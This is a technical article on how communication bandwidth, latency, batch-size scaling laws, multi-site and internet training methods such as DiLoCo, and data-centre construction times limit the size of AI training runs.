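Pipeline parallelism needs the least traffic but leaves chips idle. If a whole batch went through eight groups of layers in one piece, seven groups would be waiting at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches, which follow one another through the p groups. The idle share is then

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

or 18% with 8 groups and 32 microbatches. Newer schedules fill the gaps with calculations that can wait, but they still need about twice as many microbatches as groups. A longer pipeline thus requires a larger batch or smaller pieces.

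Combining methods limits total traffic, because each method's traffic grows with its own number of divisions, while the number of chips is the product of these numbers. If engineers divided the example only by data, the 4,096 copies would exchange more than six times as much as the mixed layout does, and no chip could hold a whole copy.

### Why finer division moves more data

Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations, and the chip must move about 3d² numbers in and out of its memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. On an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and the data movement take equally long when d is about 900. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units wait for data from the chip's own memory.

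The same geometry applies between chips. If engineers halve all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication and spread the pieces over eight times as many chips, each chip does an eighth as much arithmetic but exchanges a quarter as much data, so the data exchanged per operation doubles. Once data transfer limits the speed, eight times as many chips finish the step only four times as fast, and utilisation halves.

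Larger runs also train larger models, which might seem to keep the pieces big. But compute grows faster than the work in a single step. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so a model with N parameters needs

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

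A run with 100 times the compute therefore has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. To finish in the same time with the same kind of chip, it needs 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, the run has ten times as many steps, and each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic. In each step, then, each chip does a tenth as much arithmetic as before and has a tenth of the time to do it.

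### Where utilisation would fall

Nobody can test this on millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated it. They represented the model as a stack of matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training, and included the bandwidth and latency of the links inside and between chips. For each size of run, their program tries the possible combinations of the four methods to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They count a run as efficient if utilisation stays above 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

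With H100s in servers of eight, training runs lose efficiency beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs beyond about 10³¹ FLOP can't be completed in three months with any number of chips. These are the rounded figures in the paper's abstract. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article on the same work, gives 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹. The lower figure, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is about twenty times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

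A faster chip doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. The threshold rises from 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2017, to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100, then falls slightly for the H100. The H100 does about three times as much arithmetic per second as the A100, but its memory and network links are only about twice as fast, so it has to wait for data more often.

Crossing the first threshold would make a run expensive but not impossible. In the simplest case, with a fixed model and three-way division, utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips would deliver 4.6 times the computation. At the upper threshold, more chips add no computation.

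Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made the favourable assumptions that chips never fail, that links always run at constant speed, and that every expert receives the same number of tokens. They also left out some smaller operations that need extra data movement. Real clusters would therefore probably lose utilisation somewhat earlier, if the assumptions about batch size and the number of layers are right.

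### The latency wall

Developers can add bandwidth by buying more chips and links, but this doesn't shorten the minimum delay of a message, and that delay leads to the upper threshold on the size of a run.

A run on D tokens with batches of B tokens takes D/B steps. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is 20N/B steps. If the run has to finish in time t, each step can last at most

tB/(20N)

In each step, the data passes forward and backward through every layer. Epoch AI counts two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or four in all, with an exchange between chips after each. None can start until the one before it has finished. If the model has n layers and each multiplication with its exchange takes at least a time l, a step cannot take less than 4nl, however many chips share the work. The run is therefore possible only if

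4nl ≤ tB/(20N)

which means that

N ≤ tB/(80nl)

Epoch AI's values are three months (7.8 million seconds), a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds:

N ≤ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶)/(80 × 120 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴

The article's figure is roughly 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP by the formula C = 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ with Epoch AI's rounding. The run would take 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, a normal step took 20 seconds, so latency is still a very small part of that time.

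The 9-microsecond figure is partly based on measurement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed small matrix multiplications on an A100 and found a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software. They doubled this to allow for the network. A single message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, takes about 1 microsecond, but adding up results among the eight GPUs of one server takes about 10 microseconds. With some widely used software, the delay also grows with the number of servers. The true wall could therefore be lower than the formula gives.

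Inserting the limit on N into C = 120N² shows what the ceiling depends on:

C ≤ (3/160) × (tB/(nl))²

Doubling the batch size or the duration quadruples the ceiling, because twice as many tokens fit into the run and the model can then have twice as many parameters. A nine-month run, around the economic limit, would raise the ceiling ninefold to 1.4 × 10³² FLOP. Cutting every latency to a tenth would raise it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this reduction in latency may be the most that engineers can achieve without a radically different technology. Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property.

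Adding layers to a model lowers the limit on the size of a training run, and larger models usually have more layers. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI assumes that batch sizes grow slightly faster than that, which nearly cancels the effect of the added layers. If developers could make models wider without adding layers, the limit would rise by several orders of magnitude, but there is little research on how much this would harm the model.

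The ceiling also depends on the assumption of 20 tokens per parameter. The wall limits the number of tokens, because 1.8 billion steps of 4 million tokens make 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, whatever the size of the model. Developers often train smaller models on many more tokens than the 20-token rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model trained on the same number of tokens would have a tenth as many parameters, and the ceiling would be a tenth as high.

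The derivation also assumes that training is synchronous and that chips exchange data at every step. Methods in which chips communicate infrequently relax this assumption, though developers have pursued them mainly for training across sites that are far apart.

### How large can a batch be?

Batch size affects both thresholds, and in 2024 there was little published evidence on how it could grow. Averaging a gradient over more tokens makes it more accurate. With small batches, doubling the batch size halves the number of training steps without increasing the total number of tokens. Once the gradient is accurate enough, further precision hardly helps.

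Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with a formula from earlier work at OpenAI:

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

D is the number of tokens a run needs to reach a given prediction error, D_min the number it would need with small batches, and B_crit the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens. With batches four times as large, it needs five times the minimum. The larger batches therefore take 2.5 times as much compute as the critical batch size and save only 37.5% of the steps.

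Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size is 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's and grows with the sixth root of compute. That gives 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) reported faster growth, in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47, which gives over 100 million tokens for the same run. When Epoch AI used this law in the simulation, utilisation fell at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. An even steeper law, from an early paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved the fall to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a result Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic.

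Later work mostly supports the law of Zhang and colleagues. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip maker Cerebras, trained hundreds of models with a different design, data and way of adjusting the parameters. They found that the critical batch size grows with the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.46, and doesn't depend on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also concludes that, at a given batch size, the number of steps needed to reach a target error depends on the amount of data but hardly on the number of parameters.

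Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs 100% more. Even a batch below the critical size can waste some compute. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. In the experiments of Bergsma and colleagues, the optimal size grew more slowly than the critical size, in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power of roughly 0.4. A developer who uses very large batches to finish on time would therefore move further from the optimum as runs grow.

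The main weakness of these laws is how far they have to be extrapolated. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to a model with 302 million parameters, and their largest model had 1.2 billion. One of the largest tests by Bergsma and colleagues used a model with 3.3 billion parameters and about 10¹¹ tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, about 2,600 times as many as that test.

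Changes in training methods might allow still larger batches. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size rises during training, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them as the model improves. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters). With 10.4 billion training tokens, batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens gave almost the same prediction error, differing by at most 0.004. The law of Zhang and colleagues puts the critical batch size for that much data at about 1.2 million tokens, so the newer optimiser may work with somewhat larger batches. But the experiment used one small model and one amount of data, and its batches were too small to find the limit.

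### Models made of experts

Developers already use far larger batches than the 4 million tokens in the formula. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives a batch size of about 63 million tokens for most of the training. With Epoch AI's other values unchanged, the latency wall then stands at

N ≤ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 63 × 10⁶)/(80 × 120 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁵

parameters, or about 4 × 10³³ FLOP. This is roughly 250 times the original ceiling.

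The comparison is too favourable because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 37 billion, but the best number of training tokens could depend on either figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter, so the assumption fits this model well. Compute is then lower than 120N² by a factor of 18, the ratio of total parameters to those used per token, and the ceiling falls by the same factor. That leaves about 2 × 10³² FLOP, still more than ten times the original figure.

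In general, experts raise the ceiling only if they allow the batch size to grow by more than the square root of this ratio. For DeepSeek-V3 the square root is 4.3, and the batch was 16 times as large as Epoch AI's. But it isn't clear that the experts made the larger batch possible. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 35 million tokens for a run on 14.8 trillion tokens, without allowing for experts, and DeepSeek may have accepted some loss of efficiency to go beyond that.

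Splitting a model into experts also makes communication harder. Each expert receives only part of the batch, so the chips multiply smaller matrices and spend relatively more time moving data. The chips also have to send tokens to the right experts in every layer and collect the results, and if one expert receives too many tokens, the chips that hold the others wait. But in the simulation, which assumes that tokens are spread evenly among experts, these models stay efficient up to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ for ordinary models. That advantage depends on an untested assumption that the batch size can grow with the square root of the number of experts.

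### Newer chips and larger groups

Nvidia's newer systems have mainly enlarged the group of chips that share the fastest links, from 8 H100s in a server to 72 GB200s in a rack. Tensor parallelism, which needs heavy communication between chips, can therefore spread over more of them without using the slower network outside the rack. Link speeds have only roughly kept pace with the chips' arithmetic speed. Each GB200 has a network connection of 800 gigabits a second, compared with 400 for the H100, but does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic.

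Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated an extreme version of this change, in which every H100 in the cluster can communicate with every other at the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's link within a group. Ordinary models then stay efficient up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twenty times the original threshold. The threshold for groups of 72 H100s would presumably fall between the two. Reducing latency tenfold without faster links raises the threshold only to 10²⁹ FLOP. Making both changes raises it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, because latency becomes the main obstacle once bandwidth is plentiful.

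Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, made the most detailed calculation for the newer chips. They designed a $100 billion data centre with 1.67 million GB200s in racks of 72, and worked out how it would train a 96-trillion-parameter model. They split the run 18 ways by matrix slice within a rack, 134 ways by layer and 696 ways by data. Much of the communication can happen while the chips calculate. The rest would leave chips waiting for 5% of each step with a dense model and 20% with a mixture-of-experts model.

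These low figures depend on the fast links within the rack. If those were as slow as the links between racks, chips would spend more than 40% of each step waiting with the ordinary model and about 75% with experts. Faster links between racks would help the model with experts most. At 1,600 gigabits a second, it would spend less than 5% of each step waiting. Gherghescu and colleagues also simulated congestion, which arises when several messages take the same route. With a modern protocol that keeps each message on a single route, congestion raises the share of time spent waiting from 5% to 8% for the ordinary model and from 20% to 25% for the model with experts. Spreading each message over many routes removes most of this extra delay.

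The calculation involves an enormous batch. To keep all 134 groups of layers busy, each of the 696 copies of the model needs at least 134 passages in progress, and each passage has 32,000 tokens:

134 × 696 × 32,000 ≈ 3 billion tokens

This is almost 50 times DeepSeek-V3's batch and several times the critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues' law predicts for a run of that size. The run would also take four years, even with every chip at full speed. In three months, the same cluster could train a model of about 25 trillion parameters, for which the critical batch size would be smaller still. The design shows that the network could carry the traffic for such a batch, but it does not establish how much compute the batch would waste, and it gives no waiting times for a three-month run.

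### Measured losses

Published measurements come from much smaller systems. In *When Scaling Fails*, Gopalan and Ali (2026) trained the same model on 4 to 64 multi-GPU servers, using only data parallelism, and recorded how many training examples the system processed per second.

| Servers | Examples per second | Share of proportional growth | Variation in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 100% | 2% |
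| 8 | 1,980 | 97% | 4% |
| 16 | 3,600 | 88% | 9% |
| 32 | 5,800 | 71% | 15% |
| 64 | 8,200 | 50% | 22% |

Training was only eight times as fast with sixteen times the servers. Gopalan and Ali report that the networks had enough total bandwidth, and attribute the lost speed mainly to uneven delays. Adding servers makes it more likely that at least one is late and holds up the rest. If each server had a 1% chance of a delay in any step, a delay would affect 4% of steps with 4 servers and 47% with 64. Congestion on shared links and unequal paths from GPUs to the network add to the variation in delays.

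Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation leaves out this sort of loss because its links always run at the same speed. Software can recover part of the loss. Gopalan and Ali had servers that finished early wait briefly before starting the next step, which kept the servers more closely synchronized. With 64 servers, this raised the speed by 11% and cut the variation in step time from 22% to 9%.

These results are hard to apply to the largest clusters. Gopalan and Ali don't name the GPU or the model, or say how many GPUs each server had. They also deliberately limited the capacity between groups of servers in some of their networks. If efficiency really halved with every sixteenfold increase in servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers, enough for 100,000 H100s, would run at about an eighth of the efficiency of four servers. Gherghescu and colleagues cite reports of 40 to 60% utilisation in large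 training systems, well above what such a decline would allow. Engineers of large clusters evidently avoid most of the loss by combining several forms of parallelism and building networks for this traffic. But no published measurement shows how utilisation changes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips with the same model and software.

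## Can training be spread over sites that are far apart?

Companies can train one model at several sites if they own the sites and link them with dedicated optical fibre. Google and OpenAI have both used more than one cluster for a single run, although the distances are not public. Training over ordinary internet connections also works, but the largest known run of that kind used about 2,000 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra.

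Developers want to spread training runs over several sites because the next cluster may need more electricity or land than one site can offer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American requests for a grid connection of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. A company that divides its cluster can put each part where a few hundred megawatts are already available. Even on one campus, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs is too large for a single building, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

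### Which data can cross between buildings

In Meta's network, a message takes 7 times as long to reach a GPU in another rack as one in the same rack. It takes 15 times as long to reach another zone of the building (a large group of racks with its own switches) and 30 times as long to reach another building. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity, so if every GPU used them at once, each would get little more than a third of its normal bandwidth.

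These delays matter more when chips have to wait for one another more often. Suppose a message takes 1 microsecond within a rack and therefore 30 between buildings. With tensor parallelism, a 120-layer model needs about 480 exchanges per microbatch, one after another. The delays would add up to half a millisecond within a rack and 14 milliseconds between buildings. Over 1,000 km of fibre, where a signal takes 5 milliseconds each way, they would add up to at least 2.4 seconds. Expert parallelism has the same problem.

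Data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step, so a few milliseconds of delay make no difference to a 20-second step like Meta's. With pipeline parallelism, every delay leaves the GPUs that hold the next group of layers idle unless more microbatches are in progress. Meta therefore keeps each replica of the model within one building or zone and sends only gradients between buildings.

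### What companies have already done

Google used this arrangement before Meta described it. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes training the largest of them in multiple data centres. Each copy of the model was kept inside one group of 4,096 chips, with data parallelism between the groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a later generation, describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 chips, again in more than one data centre. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and Google attributes nearly all the remaining time to hardware failures. That percentage does not measure how fast the chips ran while they were computing, so distance could still have reduced utilisation.

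OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to the online notes *multicluster training*. Less is known about this run than about Google's training of Gemini 2.5, which used buildings that Epoch AI describes as close together, so neither case is good evidence about long distances. The best test of distance was in May 2025, when Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

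Companies are now building networks for training across distant sites. In 2025, Microsoft announced one that connects its data centres at up to 400 terabits a second and is meant to let a single job use several regions. Nvidia introduced equipment for linking data centres, which it calls "scale-across" networking, and has been updating the software its GPUs use to communicate so that it supports these links.

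The model in Meta's largest job had two trillion parameters, so its gradients take up 32 terabits at 16 bits each. If one training run used all of a 400-terabit-a-second link, it could send them in 0.08 seconds, or 0.4% of a 20-second step. For models of today's size, training across distant sites mainly requires a company willing to lay the fibre.

### A synchronous run over 23 sites

Epoch AI examined whether the same method would still be practical for a much larger run. Its example uses 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites. Together, the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

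The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. From the work of Bergsma and colleagues, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for that much data. The run then needs about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. In each update, the gradients have to travel round the ring. With links of 6,000 terabits a second this takes

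(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits)/(6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

The last term is the time light needs to cover 4,800 km of fibre. Even if all calculation had to stop during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens per batch, the run would need about 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take almost as long as the calculation. But a single campus could hardly use such small batches either, because each GPU would get only 17 tokens. A very large run therefore needs very large batches even on one campus, and distance somewhat increases that need.

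Epoch AI's example assumes that engineers already have the chips at each site working together efficiently, and it makes no allowance for hardware failures. The links would also have to be 15 times as fast as Microsoft's network, though the low cost estimate suggests that this mainly requires ordering enough fibre and switches.

### Exchanging changes less often

Where such links are missing, sites can exchange data less often than once per step. The best-known method is DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

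1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The sites send these changes over the network and average them.
5. They treat the average as if it were a gradient and use it to update the starting copy. The update also includes momentum, meaning that it carries on partly in the direction of earlier updates. All sites then continue from the new copy.

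If θ is the starting copy and θₘ the copy at site m after H steps, the average over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps (H = 100) instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. This only approximates ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and each site calculates its gradients for a slightly different model.

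The first version still needed a fast link for a short time in each round, since every site sent the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. But all sites had to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In their system, a central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that stopped can rejoin with a recent copy of the model from another site.

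*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model of 12 billion parameters with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, over links that carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower, though the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning such a run would have reserved more bandwidth. In a simulated run over eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second and data parallelism needed 198.

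Decoupling groups of chips also reduces the time lost to hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single group that could drop faulty chips and continue. The simulation assumed one failure per chip per year, nearly six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. The experiments used only thousands of real chips.

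### How much worse is the model?

Google's own tests found almost no loss of performance. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens in eight groups, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for the same model with ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but the scores differed more after further training for conversation and problem-solving. The model trained in groups then scored 18.6 rather than 21.4 on a test of general knowledge, and 35.4 rather than 23.8 on a mathematics test. Such large differences in both directions suggest that these benchmarks can't detect a small loss.

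Adding groups makes the method harder to use. The changes from different groups are almost perpendicular, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, the correction raised a small model's image score from 28.2 to 33.6, but ordinary training reached 38.2. They expect larger models and more training data to reduce the gap.

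Other experiments have found larger losses in model quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers with different chips and queues. Communication took only 6% of the time when the sites exchanged changes every 1,000 steps, but the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a run at one site. The longer interval between exchanges may be part of the reason. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a model trained on two machines that exchanged data at every step reached a perplexity of 34.1. With DiLoCo, perplexity was 35.4 when the machines exchanged changes every 128 steps and 36.4 when they did so every 512. With four machines, though, exchanging every 128 steps gave a better result than exchanging at every step, so small differences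 in these experiments mean little.

Two 2025 reviews emphasize different results from the same study by Charles and colleagues. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites the finding that DiLoCo improved with model size and sometimes did better than ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* uses the study's tables to calculate that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. Google's later method may have reduced this penalty, but no published test comes near the size of a leading model.

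For a company, the lost compute matters more than the saved bandwidth. If eight sites lost a third of their compute in this way, dedicated fibre would be far cheaper, as it adds less than 1% to the cost of the buildings in Epoch AI's example. DiLoCo is more useful to companies for other purposes, such as using idle chips in places without fast links, or combining old and new chips in one run. In one of Google's tests, groups with two generations of chips differed in speed by 18% or more, and the model was as good when the fast groups didn't wait for the slow ones as when they did.

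### Volunteers on the internet

Volunteers and small firms have to send less data between sites. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

The largest training run over the internet to date is probably *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join or leave during training. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only one in every 64 numbers in its update. Each number sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32. This made each message 64 × 32/14 ≈ 146 times smaller. Because participants sent only one message every 30 steps, total traffic was over 4,000 times smaller than with ordinary training. When Google tried 2-bit values, the prediction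 error rose by 32%. Covenant's software avoids such an increase by storing what it leaves out and adding it to later messages.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, designed a training method for people whose GPUs are too small to hold a whole model. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven groups of layers, and each participant's machine held one group. They compressed the activations sent between groups about a hundredfold to make training practical over home connections. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs, and machines left the run 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s, and the prediction error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

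The table compares the main internet runs, using six operations per parameter and token to estimate training compute.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved; up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Open |
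| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | Open; 330 machines |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several tests of common sense. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the two models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links.

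Training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, compared with fivefold for the largest company runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is about the size of GPT-4's. A network with around $30 billion of hardware, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Splitting a run among many participants also lowers the quality of the result. If the penalty for eight groups applied again with each further eightfold increase, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

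### Why reinforcement learning is different

After a model learns to predict text in pre-training, developers improve it by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a set of problems, a scoring program or another model rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The updated model then produces the next answers. Google reports that it used more compute for this stage in Gemini 2.5 than in earlier models.

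Producing the answers often takes most of the time, and in some systems over 90% of it (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *TensorHub*). Groups of chips can do this work without communicating, since each group holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own problems. Developers can therefore use chips in distant data centres, or cheap rented chips that the owner may take back at any time. INTELLECT-2, a training run over the internet, collected answers from more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

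These chips still need each new version of the model. In large systems an update arrives every few minutes to tens of minutes, and the parameters can take up several terabytes. Sending one terabyte takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, but 27 minutes at 5 gigabits a second. The links that were fast enough for Google's 12-billion-parameter DiLoCo run would be too slow here, unless the developer updated the model less often or compressed the changes.

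Ye and colleagues at ByteDance reduced this delay by having chips fetch the new parameters from nearby chips that already have them. Fewer copies then cross the slow link between data centres, and waiting time for chips at the distant site fell by a factor of up to 19. In a test with 1,024 GPUs in one data centre, it fell by a factor of up to 6.7. ByteDance already uses the system in production.

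Answers also differ greatly in length. If the whole system waits for the longest one before each update, most chips sit idle. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips move on to the next problems, so some answers come from an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. These answers are less useful because they show what the old version would have done. Longer tasks make the problem worse. If the model is updated every ten minutes, an answer that takes an hour to produce is six updates behind when it is finished.

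The longest tasks usually involve a test environment, such as a simulated computer where the model writes and runs programs. The model has to wait while a program runs, and faster AI chips don't shorten the wait. The developer also has to run thousands of copies of the environment on ordinary processors, reset them after each attempt, and replace those that crash.

### What this does to the limits on pre-training

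Epoch AI's threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run, and the latency wall above it, apply to chips that work in lockstep on the same batch. In reinforcement learning, only the chips that update the model work this way. If those chips do a fifth of the arithmetic, as in INTELLECT-2, applying the threshold to their share would allow 10²⁹ FLOP for the whole reinforcement learning stage. The threshold for pre-training would not change. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger part of total compute, the published limits on pre-training therefore become less useful for estimating how large a complete run can be.

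The gain in size comes with lower utilisation. A chip generating text must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. If chips spend 80% of their hours generating answers at 10% utilisation and the rest training at 40%, their average utilisation is 16%. The cluster then delivers less than half as much compute as it would in pre-training. Processing many answers together raises utilisation, but the chip's memory limits how many it can handle.

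Reinforcement learning has its own time limit. With one update every ten minutes, a 90-day run has about 13,000 updates, compared with 1.8 million in Epoch AI's pre-training example. More chips can produce more answers for each update, but they can't make the longest tasks finish sooner. At some point additional answers will add little, just as larger batches do in pre-training. Researchers have measured critical batch sizes for pre-training, but those measurements don't show where that point is for reinforcement learning.

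### Does spreading remove the obstacle?

Companies that can't get enough power in one place can spread pre-training over several sites they own. This mostly adds work they already know how to do. They need permits in several states, more fibre, and software that copes with more points of failure. If the estimate of 5% extra training time is roughly right, none of this would noticeably slow the growth of training compute.

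Companies still prefer to train on a single campus when they can. OpenAI trained Astra at one site in Texas, and Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of up to several gigawatts before they rely on spreading training across distant ones. One reason is flexibility, since a single campus can run any method that works across distant sites and could also run future methods that might need more communication than long-distance links allow.

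Spreading a run across sites lets a developer combine clusters it already has, which would help once runs stop getting longer, but it doesn't add chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that a run can grow faster than the developer's total stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Once the largest run uses most of the stock, its growth depends on how quickly the developer can install new chips.

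## How long does it take to bring a larger cluster into use?

The fastest builder has had 100,000 chips running within about four months of starting construction. OpenAI's largest site took 19 months to reach that number and will have taken about 29 months to reach full capacity. Lead time runs from the decision to build computing capacity to its productive use, so it also includes planning before construction and debugging afterwards. Companies publish little about either. Epoch AI has estimated that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Most of that delay would come from construction and chip supply, and it would reach five years only if investors wait for the results of one expansion before paying for the next.

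### From cleared land to running chips

A developer first needs a site, permits and a source of electricity. Builders then put up the shell and install power and cooling equipment. When a hall is ready, technicians bring in the racks of chips, connect the network and test the system. Epoch AI, which follows large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. For one planned site in Texas, it adds six months to the completion date in the state's building records. These are rules of thumb for estimating when a site starts operating, and nobody has published measurements of how long installation and testing take.

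Companies also call a site operational at different points, some when it first draws power and others when its first cluster comes online. The table therefore gives separate dates for the start of construction, the first large group of running chips, and the first public evidence of a large run. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's records of three sites in Tennessee and Texas, *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

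| | Colossus | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First large group of chips | September 2024: 100,000 H100s | October 2025: 110,000 GB200s | September 2025: about 50,000 GB200s |
| Later size | February 2025: 200,000 chips | June 2026: 946 MW | November 2026: 824 MW (estimate) |
| Evidence of a large run | February 2025: jobs on over 150,000 chips | May 2026: Grok 5 in training | September 2026: release of GPT-6 Astra |

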